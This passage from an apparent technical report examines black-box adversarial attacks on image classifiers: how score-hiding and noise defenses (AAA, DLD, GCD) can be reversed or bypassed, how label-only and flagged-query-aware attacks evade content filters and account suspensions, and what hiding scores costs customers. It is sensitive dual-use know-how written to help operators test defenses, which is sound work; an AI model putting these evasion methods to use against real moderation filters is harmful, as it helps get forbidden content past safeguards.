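Fu and colleagues argue that an attacker can't tell which line a reported margin comes from. Their formulas suggest otherwise, because the two lines never overlap within an interval. With $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, the lower line in the first interval covers reported margins up to 1.8 and the upper line covers those above 1.8. An attacker who knows these two settings can therefore undo the disguise. If $r$ is the reported margin and $b = \tau\lfloor r/\tau\rfloor$, then

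$$L = \begin{cases} b + \dfrac{r-b-h\tau}{1-h} & \text{if } r-b > h\tau \\[2mm] b + \dfrac{h\tau-(r-b)}{h} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A reported margin of 0.15 gives (1.8 − 0.15)/0.3 = 5.5, and a reported margin of 5.51 gives (5.51 − 1.8)/0.7 = 5.3. Both match the true margins in the table. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker first takes the logarithm of the ratio between the top two. Each query then reveals the true margin, so an ordinary score-based attack can proceed as if there were no defense.

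This is a calculation rather than an experiment, and none of the four tactics above uses it. The operator could keep $\tau$ and $h$ secret. But if they are the same for every query, an attacker could query a series of images that gradually blend one picture into another and look for the two lines in the reported margins.

The formula for AAA-linear is even easier to undo, since applying it to the reported margin returns the true one. The recovered value would be approximate, because AAA also adjusts the confidence. AAA-sine is harder to reverse because up to three true margins can produce the same reported one, so the attacker would need neighbouring queries to tell them apart.

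### Gradient Confusion Defense

AAA and DLD need only the network's outputs. The Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), which Javeri and colleagues introduced in 2026, also uses the network's internal derivatives to calculate how the scores respond to each pixel. Ideally, it would choose scores $\tilde p$ that solve

$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla \tilde L(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\tilde p(x)-p(x)\|_1 \le 0.5,$$

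where $p$ contains the true scores and $L$ and $\tilde L$ are the true and reported margins, here calculated from probabilities. A negative product means that following the reported slope downhill takes the attacker uphill on the true one. The exact problem is circular, because the altered scores determine their own slope, so GCD solves an approximation. If the result changes the top class, GCD swaps the scores back. The calculation takes about 15% more time per prediction.

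On a CIFAR-10 network, with 1,000 queries and an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the Square Attack succeeded on 99.4% of pictures when there was no defense, 43.4% with AAA-sine and 30.7% with GCD. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, AAA-sine was the better defense, with an attack success rate of 26.7% compared with 33.8% for GCD.

GCD distorts the scores more than the other defenses tested. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to one picture's scores add up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA-sine. A total of 0.58 is equivalent to moving 0.29 of the probability from some classes to others. It also exceeds the limit of 0.5 in the formula, perhaps because GCD rescales the scores after solving the problem.

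Javeri and colleagues attribute the protection to the angle between the true and reported slopes. They prove that, for very small random steps, the chance of a wrong accept-or-reject decision is at least the angle divided by 180 degrees. On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the angle averaged 25 to 28 degrees, so about 15% of the decisions would be wrong. An attacker who follows a slope 28 degrees off still makes 88% of the possible progress with each small step. An attacker with a rough gradient estimate could make up the loss by using about 1.3 times as many random directions. Angles of this size can hardly explain why the attack's success rate fell by more than two-thirds. Javeri and colleagues caution that the angles do not establish why GCD did well against adaptive attacks.

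Those adaptive attacks were also weak tests. One averages ten answers to the same query, but GCD always gives the same answer, so nine of the ten queries are wasted. The other reverses direction when progress stops, as Fu and colleagues' attack does. On the vision transformer, they succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of pictures. If the L-infinity limit was the same as in the main experiments, both did worse than the unmodified Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8%. GCD did better than AAA-sine, whose worst result was an attack success rate of 40.5%, but neither attack was designed to exploit the way GCD calculates its scores.

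### What happens when the attacker ignores the scores

Javeri and colleagues did not test GCD against label-only attacks. Fu and colleagues concede that DLD neither helps nor harms against these attacks, and the same is true of GCD because it keeps the top class.

Chen and colleagues also say that AAA doesn't apply to label-only attacks, but they consider such attacks too inefficient to matter. As evidence, they ran RamBoAttack, a label-only attack, on the undefended CIFAR-10 network with 2,500 queries. With an L2 limit of 1, RamBoAttack barely changed accuracy, while the Square Attack reduced it to 2.2%. RamBoAttack needed a limit of 2.5 to reduce accuracy to 10.4%.

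That comparison depends on the choice of attack. RayS, an attack published two years before AAA, fooled a classifier on nearly every CIFAR-10 picture within the L-infinity limit of Chen and colleagues' main test, typically in a few hundred queries. The two tests used different networks, but AAA cannot affect RayS because RayS ignores the scores. An operator should therefore not expect the 80.6% accuracy in Chen and colleagues' table to hold against such an attack.

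Label-only attacks also set DLD's worst case, rather than the 66.3% from simulated annealing. DPAttack, a label-only attack, fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every photograph at the L-infinity limit that Fu and colleagues used, with fewer queries than they allowed.

### Adding noise that can change the label

Random input noise changes each submitted picture slightly before the network classifies it. The scores then vary from query to query, and a picture near the decision boundary can get a different label. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the noise lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on ImageNet, but raised accuracy under the Square Attack by 49 and 41 points, respectively.

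Adding more noise can lower accuracy, even under attack. When Fu and colleagues doubled the noise on RegNet-Y, accuracy on unattacked pictures fell from 97.7% to 95.7%. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 53.8% under the minimizing attack but fell from 62.5% to 58.4% under simulated annealing.

A defense can also add noise to the intermediate values that pass between the network's layers, as in the randomized features method that Javeri and colleagues describe. Adding noise to the raw outputs is simpler, but in their tests on an ImageNet ResNet-50, it reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points, and the Square Attack still succeeded on 83.5% of pictures within the L-infinity limit.

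Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, try to reduce the loss of accuracy by adding noise only when the top score is low. They argue that ordinary pictures usually get high scores, whereas an attacker who uses only labels has to query close to the decision boundary. For ImageNet, they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all the scores of any picture whose top score is under a threshold of 0.3. This lowers accuracy by 0.5 points on ResNet-50 and 1.5 on Inception-v3. Raising the threshold above 0.6 brings the loss close to 5 points.

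Aithal and Li report that the defense reduces attack success to almost zero. They also tested label-only attacks, including the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. One of their measures counts an attack as successful if the picture receives the target label, however far it is from the original. By that measure, label-only attacks always succeed on an undefended network, since they start from a picture of the target class. A failure against the defense may therefore only mean that the attack ended in the noisy zone. The attacker could move the picture back into the target region until its top score exceeds 0.3 and the noise stops, but the picture would then differ more from the original.

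The threshold leaves part of the boundary unprotected. If bagel and pretzel tie at 0.45, the picture is on the decision boundary, but its top score is too high to trigger the noise. A threshold of 0.7, which Aithal and Li use for MNIST and CIFAR-10, avoids this problem, because two tied classes can score at most 0.5 each.

The average loss in accuracy also understates the effect of the noise on the pictures it affects. With 1,000 classes and a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest random addition is typically about 0.32. If the class "bagel" leads with a score of 0.25 and the other scores are close to zero, it stays in first place only about one time in four. Otherwise the service returns an arbitrary class. This randomness obstructs a targeted attack, but it could help an untargeted attacker, who would only need to push the top score below 0.3 to get a wrong label most of the time.

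### Binary search, averaging and PopSkipJump

Random answers affect the two parts of HopSkipJump very differently. In the binary search for the boundary, a single wrong answer makes the attacker discard the half of the line that contains the boundary, and later queries can't recover it. On MNIST, with 784 pixel values, the search takes about 15 queries. If 5% of the answers are wrong, the chance of a search with no errors is $0.95^{15}$, or 46%, so more than half of the searches lose the boundary.

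Estimating the direction of the boundary is more forgiving, because a wrong label only puts the wrong sign on one of many directions. If each answer flips with probability $\nu$, the useful part of the average shrinks by a factor of $1-2\nu$. The formula for labels becomes

$$\cos_{\text{label}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\pi d}{2B(1-2\nu)^2}}}.$$

At a noise rate of $\nu$, the attacker can compensate by using $1/(1-2\nu)^2$ times as many directions, which is 1.23 times at 5% noise and 1.56 times at 10%.

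The attacker can send every query three times and take the majority answer. At 5% noise, this reduces the error rate per answer to 0.7%, and about 90% of the 15-step searches succeed. But it also triples the queries for the direction estimate, which needed only 23% more to offset the noise.

*PopSkipJump* adapts each part separately. For the search, it assumes that the probability of getting the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two pictures. The attacker starts out unsure where the curve is centred, how steep it is and how noisy the answers are. After each query, the attacker updates estimates of all three with Bayes' rule, then queries the point that should reveal the most about them. One wrong answer shifts the estimates a little, and later answers can correct it. The search stops when further queries would save fewer queries in the next stage than they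 use.

The attack then uses the estimated noise to choose how many directions to test. It picks the number that should give the same cosine as HopSkipJump would get from a classifier without noise. As the noise disappears, the method becomes ordinary HopSkipJump.

The table shows the median size of the adversarial change on MNIST when the service replaced some labels with random other ones.

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, three votes | PopSkipJump |
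|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

At 10% noise, PopSkipJump used about 1.4 times as many queries as HopSkipJump and found changes one-sixth the size. Voting used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and did worse. The paper also reports that PopSkipJump overcomes existing randomized defenses and that these defenses add almost no robustness to label-only attacks. An operator who sees HopSkipJump fail against a noisy service should therefore suspect the attack's binary search before crediting the defense.

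### Fresh noise and fixed noise

Most of these defenses draw fresh noise for every query, so an attacker can send the same picture repeatedly and average the answers. The remaining noise shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats. The random version of DLD fails in a similar way. The attacker repeats a query until two different margins appear and knows that the larger one comes from the upper line, which rises and falls with the true margin. Fu and colleagues calculate that this takes five queries on average when both lines are equally likely. The correct figure is three, because after the first answer it takes two more queries on average to get a different one. Fu and colleagues prefer the version that gives the same picture the same answer every time.

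The two versions performed almost identically in their experiments, with 66.6% and 66.3% accuracy under simulated annealing on RegNet-Y. None of the tactics repeated queries, so the tests couldn't show the difference.

Some random disguises fail even without repetition. Dashtbani and colleagues' Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the raw outputs for a query by the same random number, which leaves the ratio between any two gaps unchanged. In the bagel example, the gap between bagel and pretzel is always 0.96 times the gap between pretzel and French loaf. This ratio reaches zero at the boundary, so an attacker could try to lower it instead of the margin.

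On a label-only service, fresh noise can give back some of the information that the operator withheld. For a picture just inside the bagel region, the service would always return "bagel" without noise, but with noise it might return "bagel" in 80 of 100 queries, and in 70 after a helpful change, so an attacker can use the frequency as a score. *PopSkipJump* notes more generally that repeated queries can recover a random classifier's label probabilities at any picture to any precision. Far from the boundary, the noise never changes the label, so an attacker learns nothing from the frequency.

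An attacker may not need to analyse the noise. If an altered picture gets the wrong label one time in five, the attacker can keep submitting it and will need five attempts on average to get that label. That may be enough for an attacker who needs to get a forbidden picture past a filter just once.

A service can compute the noise from the picture itself, for example by using the file's contents to seed the random number generator. The same file then always gets the same answer, so sending it again reveals nothing new. Customers may also prefer consistent answers, though someone whose picture is mislabeled because of the noise can't fix it by trying again.

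Fixing the noise for each picture doesn't stop an attacker from averaging over different pictures. HopSkipJump's direction estimate already uses a new picture for every query, so if each picture has its own noise, the errors still cancel. For the binary search, an attacker can repeat a query after changing one pixel by a single brightness step, which barely affects the network's scores but produces new noise. If the operator gives all similar pictures the same noise, the service becomes consistent among them again, and ordinary HopSkipJump can follow the slightly shifted decision boundary.

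## Testing a restricted service and counting the attacker's cost

The HopSkipJump attack can fail against a noisy service that PopSkipJump defeats, so one failed attack is weak evidence that restricting the output protects a service. An operator has to compare several attacks on the same pictures, then convert their query counts into losses that would matter to an attacker, such as money, time or suspended accounts.

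### The test in order

The operator can run most of the test on a private copy of the classifier, behind the same code that prepares the public response.

1. Record everything the service returns, including the order and length of lists, error messages, and fields that the web page doesn't display. A service that lists only labels scoring at least 0.5 reveals when a score crosses 0.5, even if it prints no numbers. An attacker can use that cut-off in the same way as a rounding threshold.
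2. Fix the attacker's goal, the size limit and the set of pictures. Test untargeted and targeted attacks separately, on pictures that the classifier gets right.
3. Measure white-box robustness with a gradient attack such as PGD, at the same size limit. If PGD finds adversarial examples for 95% of the pictures, the later steps measure how long a query attacker takes to find them.
4. Run a strong score-based attack on the full scores, then on the restricted output. The Square Attack is a reasonable choice, since Andriushchenko and coauthors found that it needed far fewer queries than the other score-based attacks they ran on three ImageNet networks. If the restricted output still contains some scores, adapt the attack to them, for example by using larger test steps on rounded scores.
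5. Run label-only attacks from at least two families, such as HopSkipJump or CGBA, which follow the boundary, and RayS, which searches along rays. Add an attack with a surrogate model if attackers could get hold of a similar classifier.
6. For each attack, plot the share of pictures on which it has succeeded against the number of queries. At any query budget, the highest curve is the best estimate of the risk.

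Testing on more pictures also makes the measured success rate more precise. If an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 pictures, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and at the same success rate on 1,000 pictures it falls to 2.5. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and the results hardly changed from set to set. With a limit of 10,000 queries per picture, testing one attack on 1,000 pictures takes up to 10 million predictions, or just under three hours on a machine that makes 1,000 predictions per second.

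A curve is more useful than an average because averages usually exclude failed attacks. In the BlackboxBench results for one adversarially trained network, the ZOsign-SGD attack averaged 400 queries and the Square Attack averaged 1,904. But ZOsign-SGD succeeded on only 17% of the pictures, compared with 34% for the Square Attack, so its average is lower partly because it failed on more of the harder ones.

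The left end of the curve matters especially when an attacker can choose which picture to alter. Zheng and colleagues found that some pictures resist every query attack or take a very large number of queries, and they link this to how far a picture is from the decision boundary. An attacker who has to alter one particular photograph may have one of these, but an attacker who only needs to get any one of a hundred forbidden pictures past a filter can concentrate on the easiest.

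### How an incomplete test misleads

The worst mistake in testing a restricted service is to run only the score-based attack that the restriction was built to stop. Suppose an operator runs one such attack, PPBA, on a CIFAR-10 network before and after hiding the scores. With full scores and an L2 limit, PPBA succeeded on 99.1% of pictures in BlackboxBench, using 323 queries on average. With labels only, its success rate would drop to nearly zero. The operator might then report that the defense worked, even though the Triangle Attack, which uses only labels, succeeded on every picture with an average of 487 queries.

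Testing a single label-only attack can be almost as misleading. On the same ResNet-50, untargeted attacks with an L-infinity limit gave these results:

| Label-only attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 77% | 2,100 |
| HopSkipJump | 91% | 1,906 |
| CISA | 100% | 1,033 |
| RayS | 100% | 512 |
| SignFlip | 100% | 203 |

No single attack is best in every setting. An operator who tried only HopSkipJump would overestimate the queries needed by a factor of nine. CISA, which uses a surrogate model, was the best label-only attack in Zheng and colleagues' ImageNet tests, but in this test it needed five times as many queries as SignFlip. With an L2 limit, CISA again needed the fewest queries, 256, while the original Boundary Attack succeeded on only 5% of pictures.

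The choice of attack matters even more when testing a randomized service, because the same noise could look like complete protection or very little depending on which attack the operator picks. BlackboxBench includes a network that adds random noise to its inputs. With an L2 limit, the Square Attack succeeded on 39% of pictures against this network, while NES, an older and usually slower attack, succeeded on 91%. Among the label-only attacks with an L-infinity limit, OPT and Sign-OPT failed on every picture, while RayS succeeded on 75%.

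Without the white-box measurement, the operator can't tell what a low success rate means. If query attacks succeed on 20% of pictures and PGD on 98%, most pictures have adversarial examples that the query attacks missed but that a better attack or a larger budget could find. If PGD also succeeds on only 20%, the classifier is probably fairly robust at that size limit. PGD can miss adversarial examples too, as RayS showed on three defended networks, so the reference should be the highest success rate that any attack achieves.

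### The current price of hiding scores

BlackboxBench runs both kinds of attack on the same networks, so it is the closest available measure of how much harder hiding the scores makes an attack. It covers 29 query attacks. The table compares the fastest attacks that don't use a surrogate, all run against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. Each entry gives the average number of queries, the median in brackets, and the success rate.

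| Goal and size measure | Full scores | Label only | Increase in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, L2 | PPBA: 323 (122), 99.1% | Triangle Attack: 487 (225), 100% | 1.5 times |
| Targeted, L-infinity | PPBA: 490 (267), 100% | RayS: 1,982 (1,254), 100% | 4.0 times |
| Targeted, L2 | PPBA: 2,076 (711), 92.8% | Triangle Attack: 4,268 (2,780), 92% | 2.1 times |

(BlackboxBench includes a targeted version of RayS, although Chen and Gu designed the attack for untargeted use.)

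Hiding the scores multiplies the mean number of queries these attacks need by 1.5 to 4, and the median by 1.8 to 4.7. These increases are far smaller than the 54-fold increase Ilyas and colleagues measured in 2018 when they removed the last score, mostly because label-only attacks have improved.

The difference in query counts between label-only and score-based attacks varies more, in both directions, when attackers use surrogate models. In untargeted L2 attacks, CISA averaged 256 queries using only labels, fewer than any score-based attack in the results, with or without a surrogate. In targeted L-infinity attacks, CISA averaged 1,866 queries, about 12 times the 158 averaged by MCG, the fastest score-based attack with a surrogate.

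MCG did even better in untargeted L-infinity attacks, averaging 38 queries with a median of one, while SignFlip, which uses only labels, averaged 203. The median of one probably means that the example made on the surrogate usually worked on the first query. A label-only attacker could submit the same example and see whether the label had changed. Hiding the scores therefore probably adds fewer queries in this setting than the fivefold gap suggests.

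All these ratios call for caution because, on an adversarially trained network, the label-only attacks did better than the score-based ones in all three settings of the table. The best success rates were 72% against 58% for untargeted L2, 38% against 17% for targeted L-infinity, and 86% against 8% for targeted L2. Since having the scores cannot hurt an attacker, either the score-based attacks were badly suited to that network, or the two groups had different limits on perturbation size or number of queries. If the label-only attacks had a looser limit, hiding the scores hinders attackers more than the table shows, and the targeted L2 row is the least reliable. Readers should check the limits in the benchmark's settings before relying on the ratios.

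CIFAR-10 pictures are also much smaller than ImageNet photographs. In Zheng and colleagues' ImageNet tests, ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 generally resisted query attacks for longer than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. An operator can start planning with a ratio from one network, but their own classifier may give a different one.

### Money and time

With $Q$ queries, a price of $p$ dollars per 1,000 requests and a limit of $r$ requests per minute, one adversarial example costs

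$$\text{money} = \frac{Q\,p}{1000}, \qquad \text{time} = \frac{Q}{r}\ \text{minutes}.$$

In 2018, Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 requests, and Google's limit around that time was 1,800 requests per minute. Limits for ordinary users can be much stricter. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the daily limit on the social network X as 2,400 posts per account. The next table applies these figures to some of the query counts.

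| Attack | Queries | Price | At 1,800 per minute | At 2,400 per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted L2, full scores | 323 | $0.77 | 11 seconds | 3 hours |
| Untargeted L2, label only | 487 | $1.17 | 16 seconds | 5 hours |
| Targeted L-infinity, full scores | 490 | $1.18 | 16 seconds | 5 hours |
| Targeted L-infinity, label only | 1,982 | $4.76 | 66 seconds | 20 hours |
| A budget of 10,000 queries | 10,000 | $24 | 5.6 minutes | 4 days |
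| The label-only attack of 2018 | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 25 hours | 3 years |

At these prices, hiding the scores adds 40 cents to the cost of the untargeted attack and $3.58 to the targeted one. Even a fourfold increase is unlikely to deter anyone if it amounts to less than four dollars. An operator should redo this calculation with the service's own price and query limit, because the same ratio can add a minute to an attack on one service and most of a day on another.

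The formula gives the cost per picture. Attackers who need 1,000 altered pictures pay 1,000 times as much, unless they train a surrogate once and reuse it. They may also be able to spread the work over several accounts, which reduces the time but not the price.

For some models neither limit applies. Suya and colleagues describe a classifier that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the model's parameters. The attacker can query it as often as the hardware allows. They also argue that evaluations should count the attacker's local computing time, which query counts don't include. When they gave transfer attacks equal time instead of equal numbers of steps, some of the faster ones had time for more steps and reached higher success rates.

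### Queries that the service flags

A photo-labelling service has no reason to be suspicious of a customer who keeps submitting bagels. A filter for forbidden content is different, because each time it recognizes a forbidden picture the operator can warn or suspend the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count flagged queries, meaning those that the classifier assigns to the class the attacker wants to evade. They write the total cost as

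$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one.

All of the measured attacks sent many flagged queries. HopSkipJump's test copies lie on both sides of the boundary, so about half of them get the forbidden label. The share was 74% for RayS and 84% for the Boundary Attack.

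Binary search also wastes flagged queries. Suppose the attacker divides the line between a harmless picture and the forbidden one into 10,000 steps. Binary search finds the boundary in about 14 queries, around seven of them flagged. Moving one step at a time from the harmless end takes up to 10,000 queries, but the search ends at the first flagged one. A compromise is to move in strides of 100 steps until the service flags a picture, then search the last stride step by step. This takes at most about 200 queries, two of them flagged. The paper's title refers to a classic puzzle with the same structure, which asks for the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall.

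This changes which attacks are efficient. OPT measures a distance for every test direction, which made it slower than Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. With a step-by-step search, measuring each distance takes only one flagged query and gives far more information than a single label. The table shows how many queries several versions needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10, or a median L-infinity distance of 8/255 for RayS, in untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The figures are rounded and calculated from ratios reported by Debenedetti and colleagues.

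| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| OPT, two-stage search | about 23,200 | about 1,220 |
| OPT, step-by-step search | about 1.7 million | 686 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump with OPT's slopes, step-by-step search | about 1.1 million | about 610 |
| RayS | 328 | 244 |
| RayS, step-by-step search | about 390 | about 103 |
| RayS, two-stage search | about 215 | about 138 |

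Across the experiments, the modified attacks reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The L2 attacks needed far more harmless queries to achieve this. The modified HopSkipJump avoided about 340 flagged queries but sent more than 1.1 million extra harmless ones, so it helps the attacker only if avoiding one flagged query is worth sending about 3,300 harmless ones. The tradeoff is much better for the attacker with RayS. Its modified versions also stop measuring a new distance once it is clearly shorter than the old one, so the two-stage version needs fewer queries of both kinds.

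Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of two social networks that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a harmless one. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users upload 1,000 photos to a single album. X suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guess means five to ten. At seven violations per account, an attacker would use up about 35 accounts on one picture with ordinary RayS, and about 15 with the step-by-step version. If new accounts are hard to get, suspending accounts can be a much stronger deterrent than hiding scores, which adds 40 cents to the cost of an untargeted attack.

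Hiding scores may protect a classifier less when the service punishes flagged queries. Most score-based attacks start from the forbidden picture and stay on its side of the boundary until they succeed, so nearly all their queries are flagged. A label-only attack sends a large share of its queries from the harmless side. In the untargeted L2 comparison, nearly all 323 queries from PPBA, a score-based attack, would be flagged. The label-only Triangle Attack uses 487 queries, but if half were flagged, only about 240 would count. Hiding scores might therefore not increase the number of flagged queries that existing attacks need. This is an estimate, since BlackboxBench doesn't count flagged queries separately. An attacker with scores could also learn to search from the harmless side.

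Debenedetti and colleagues also evaded a commercial detector of sexual images using only whether it flagged each picture.

Attacks that use surrogates can be counted the same way. A pure transfer attack sends no flagged queries while it searches, but training a surrogate on the service's answers requires some, because the surrogate needs examples of forbidden pictures as well as harmless ones. An operator who tests a filter should report total and flagged queries separately, as Debenedetti and colleagues recommend, so that others can decide how much weight to give each.

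### Attacks for any cost ratio

Step-by-step search makes sense only if harmless queries use almost none of the attacker's resources, and Salmani and colleagues point out that they often use more. An ordinary label-only attack with half its queries flagged would reach ten violations after about 20 posts. The modified HopSkipJump avoids some of those violations, but at 2,400 posts a day, its 1.1 million harmless queries would take one account well over a year. If the attacker opened a new account each time one reached its daily limit, the harmless queries would use up more accounts than the flagged queries.

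Their framework lets the attacker choose a cost ratio $c^*$, the cost of a flagged query divided by that of a harmless one, and adjusts two parts of the attack to it. The first is the search for the boundary. Binary search tests the midpoint, but their version tests a point

$$\frac{1}{c^*+1}$$

of the way from the harmless end of the remaining interval. With $c^* = 1$ this is binary search, and with a very large $c^*$ it becomes a step-by-step search. With $c^* = 9$ it tests a point a tenth of the way along. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere, locating it to one part in 10,000 takes about 28 queries on average, of which about three are flagged. Binary search takes about 13, with six or seven flagged. The total cost falls from about 66 units to 51. At a ratio of 1,000, Salmani and colleagues found that binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their method.

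The second change is to HopSkipJump's direction estimate. Debenedetti and colleagues thought this step would be hard to improve, because the copies have to fall on both sides of the boundary, and replaced it with OPT's slopes. Salmani and colleagues kept it but moved the centre of the copies slightly into the harmless region. Fewer copies are then flagged, and each flagged copy gets more weight in the average because it is rarer and more informative.

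According to the formulas for a flat boundary, 100 copies at the boundary produce about 50 flagged queries. If the attacker moves far enough away that only 10% are flagged, an equally good estimate takes about 186 copies, of which 19 are flagged. With a cost ratio of 10 between flagged and unflagged queries, the total cost falls from 550 units to about 353. At a distance where only 1% are flagged, the estimate takes about 890 copies, of which nine are flagged. That is less than a fifth as many flagged queries as at the boundary, for about nine times as many queries overall, a far better tradeoff than the thousandfold increases of the step-by-step versions.

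Salmani and colleagues report that their attacks improve on existing ones by up to 40% in some settings, and that they outperform step-by-step attacks even when only flagged queries count. An operator therefore can't measure the protection with a single query count. The operator has to test with an attack suited to the service's own prices and penalties, and test again if those penalties change.

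### Unknown resizing and cropping

Most laboratory tests give the classifier a picture of exactly the right size. A real service accepts pictures of many sizes, then crops and shrinks them before classification. An attacker who doesn't know how the service does this can waste part of each query.

Suppose a service crops a 256 by 256 picture to its central 224 by 224 square, which contains 77% of the pixels. Changes to the other pixels have no effect. An attacker who estimates a direction from random changes to the whole picture needs about 1.3 times as many queries, because the formula for labels depends on the ratio of values to directions.

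Shrinking the picture matters more. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values, but the classifier may receive only 150,528 after resizing. By the same formula, an attacker who draws random directions at the original size needs about 20 times as many queries as one who draws them at the reduced size. Resizing by averaging neighbouring pixels also cancels much of the random change in each test copy, so the attacker has to take larger steps.

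Attacks that use smooth patterns or large blocks should lose much less efficiency, because shrinking a picture removes fine detail but preserves a block tens of pixels wide. QEBA's low-frequency directions and the early stages of RayS should keep most of their efficiency, while HopSkipJump in the full space should lose the most. These calculations assume a flat boundary, and an operator can check them by running the same attacks with and without the resizing step.

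The rounding in ordinary image files also limits even RayS. Debenedetti and colleagues note that RayS can then measure the L-infinity distance only in whole brightness steps, so it misses any smaller improvement.

However, keeping the preprocessing secret is weak protection. It is usually the same for every picture, so an attacker who works it out once can use it in all later attacks, and common input sizes such as 224 by 224 are easy to guess. The attacker can then search only for changes that survive the crop and the resizing, and avoid most of the extra work. The operator should therefore run the test twice through the real upload path, first with an attacker who ignores the preprocessing and then with one who knows it, and plan for the second result.

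## What legitimate users lose, and how to choose an output format

In BlackboxBench, the fastest attacks that don't use a surrogate model needed 1.5 to 4 times as many queries when the scores were hidden. An operator who hides scores from attackers usually hides them from customers too, and how much customers lose depends on how they use the scores. Some never look at them, but others use them to decide which predictions a person has to check, and would need far more staff without them.

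### What customers do with a score

Many customers set their own threshold. Amazon's image analysis service, Rekognition, gives two faces a similarity score from 0 to 100 and leaves the customer to decide whether they match. Amazon suggests a threshold such as 95 for checking identities, where some people will try to cheat. It suggests 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos, because lighting and poses vary more and few people have a reason to fool the system.

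A badly chosen threshold can do damage. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's facial recognition service to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and got 28 wrong matches. Amazon replied that its default confidence threshold of 80% was wrong for public safety uses, which should require 99% (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, 2018). Customers can follow that advice only if the service returns scores or lets them set the threshold.

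Customers can also use scores to decide which predictions to double-check. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describes choosing pictures for human review either by taking those below a confidence threshold or by taking a random sample. If the service returns labels without scores, only the random sample is possible.

Scores also let users rank inputs. A moderator with time to review only 50 of 500 flagged pictures can start with those that score highest. A top-k list without scores doesn't help with this, because it ranks the classes within each picture and the moderator needs to compare different pictures on the same class.

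Customers who run two classifiers can average their scores. If one gives bagel 0.56 and pretzel 0.44, and the other gives bagel 0.10 and pretzel 0.90, the averages are 0.33 for bagel and 0.67 for pretzel. Pretzel wins clearly, whereas labels alone would produce a tie.

Finally, scores help customers diagnose errors. A wrong label at 0.51 is a close call, whereas a run of wrong labels at 0.99 suggests a fault in the classifier or a new kind of picture. AWS advises customers to retest periodically, since changes in their pictures or the service can change the results.

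### When a prediction is worth checking

The rule for sending doubtful cases to people goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A classifier should leave a case undecided when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of setting the case aside. If $p$ is the probability that the predicted label is right, $C_e$ the cost of an error and $C_r$ the cost of a review, a customer should ask for a review when

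$$(1-p)\,C_e > C_r, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

The rule holds for any number of classes if $p$ is the probability of the most likely class, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes.

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 items, 8,000 with a confidence of 0.99 and 2,000 with a confidence of 0.70. An error costs 10, a review costs 1, and the reviewers never make mistakes. The confidence threshold for review is then 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If the scores are accurate, the classifier makes 80 errors in the first group and 600 in the second.

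| What the customer does | Errors left | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 680 | 0 | 6,800 |
| Reviews every item | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviews items below 0.9 | 80 | 2,000 | 2,800 |

A customer who sees only labels can do no better than the first row. Reviewing a random sample costs more than it saves, because each review costs 1 and prevents an average of 0.068 errors, worth 0.68. A thousand random reviews would catch about 68 errors, compared with 300 if the same number of reviews went to the doubtful group.

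The scores therefore save this customer 4,000 reviews per 10,000 items, or $2,000 if a review costs 50 cents. At the prices in the previous section, hiding the scores added between 40 cents and $3.58 to the cost of one adversarial example.

If reviewers get 5% of their cases wrong, each review costs 1.5 on average, the threshold falls to 0.85, and selective review costs 3,800. That is still well below 6,800, so the conclusion doesn't depend on perfect reviewers.

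### How much rounding costs the customer

Rounding to one decimal turns the two scores in the example into 1.0 and 0.7. The customer can still tell the groups apart, and the cost stays at 2,800. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains why: the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

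Rounding does harm when scores on both sides of the threshold round to the same value. At one decimal, scores from 0.85 up to 0.95 become 0.9, and this customer's threshold of 0.9 is in the middle of that range. Rounding did no harm in the example only because no items had scores in that range.

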